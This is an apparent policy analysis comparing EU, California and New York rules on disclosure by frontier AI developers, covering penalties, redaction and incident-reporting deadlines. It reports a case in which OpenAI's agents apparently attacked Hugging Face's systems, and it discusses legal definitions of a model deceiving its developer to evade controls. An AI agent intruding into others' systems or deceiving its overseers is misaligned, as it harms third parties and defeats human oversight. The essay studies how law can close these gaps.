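American state laws rely less on requests. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which has applied since January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. They must also publish a report when they release a new model, and send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. New York's RAISE Act is similar and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

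| | EU AI Act | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duty to inform | Answer requests, keep records of tests, report serious incidents | Publish a framework and reports on new models, report critical incidents | Publish a framework, report safety incidents |
| False statements | Fine for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers | Ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk | The attorney general can sue over false statements |
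| Maximum penalty | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| Compulsory independent audit | No general audit, but the Commission can evaluate a model | No | No |
| Default inference about safety | None | None | None |

California's law covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the figure in the EU's presumption. Norbridge's model, at 1.08 × 10^25, is just inside the EU's category but far below California's threshold, so the state would not be entitled to a report on it, however dangerous it was.

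SB 53 makes an exception for false statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. This protects a developer like Calloway if it was careful but its low score turns out to be wrong. It could also help a developer that avoided running the test, since it is easier to keep a sincere belief without the result. The central question would then be whether that belief was reasonable.

A developer may redact what it publishes, for example to protect trade secrets or security. It must describe what it removed and why, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the full version for five years, so the evidence should still exist if the attorney general later sues. This helps a regulator that cannot check everything at the time, and it avoids some of the difficulty American courts have with records that disappeared before anyone threatened to sue.

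The penalties are small for companies of this size. If honesty would cost Norbridge €500 million and a lie only about €1 million extra on discovery, the state would have to catch 99.8% of lies to deter the company from lying. That calculation makes California's law look somewhat weaker than it is, because SB 53 doesn't give officials the power to order safeguards after a bad report. An honest report therefore harms a developer less there than in the EU, mainly through bad publicity and the risk of lawsuits. But it also gives the state less protection, because officials can't use it to order safeguards.

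New York's legislature approved penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The governor signed the law in December 2025 after agreeing to amendments that cut those maximums to $1 million and $3 million and brought much of the text closer to California's law.

### When the clock starts

California and New York both set deadlines for reporting incidents, but the clock starts only when the developer identifies the incident. California allows 15 days after a developer discovers a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York allows 72 hours after a developer determines that an incident has occurred. In the EU, the Act requires reports "without undue delay", and the code of practice that OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed allows five days for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach.

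The Hugging Face attack shows how much the starting point matters. OpenAI's own technical report dates the attack to 11–13 July and OpenAI's discovery that its agents had probably carried it out to 20 July. Hugging Face had already disclosed the attack publicly on 16 July. If each rule had applied and the clock had started on 20 July, the reports would have been due on these dates:

| Rule | Time allowed | Report due |
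|---|---|---|
| New York | 72 hours | 23 July |
| EU code of practice | 5 days | 25 July |
| California | 15 days | 4 August |

Even under the strictest of the three rules, OpenAI could have reported ten days after the attack ended without being late. By then the public would have known about the attack for a week, but not who was behind it. A shorter deadline would have made little difference, because most of the delay under New York's rule came before the discovery. A deadline that ran from when a careful developer should have noticed would give companies a better reason to watch their agents, but it would also lead to disputes about what a careful developer would have seen.

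The definition of a critical safety incident in California's SB 53 might not cover an attack in which an AI agent breaks into another company but injures nobody, so a developer could stay silent about it and still comply fully with the law. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls can also count, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

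The government whose systems an agent has reached needs the information most urgently. Punto Informatico mentions attacks on European, Australian and American sites. A report to a regulator in Sacramento or Brussels won't reach an agency in Canberra unless somebody passes it on. The victim of an intrusion may need to change passwords or check records within hours, so a law could require the developer to directly notify any organisation whose systems an agent entered, separately from the fuller report to the regulator. The first notice could be short and uncertain, and the developer could correct it later without penalty.

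### Federal pre-emption

Federal law can override, or pre-empt, state law in the United States. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order did not repeal any of those laws. A court could strike one down, for instance if it found the law interfered too much with trade between states, and Congress could replace them all with a federal statute.

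The effect of such a statute on missing safety information would depend more on what it required of developers than on whether it overrode state law. If it only cancelled state duties, regulators would have to rely on what developers volunteered. A federal law that required developers to answer a regulator's questions could go well beyond SB 53 and the RAISE Act, neither of which gives officials a power equivalent to Article 91.
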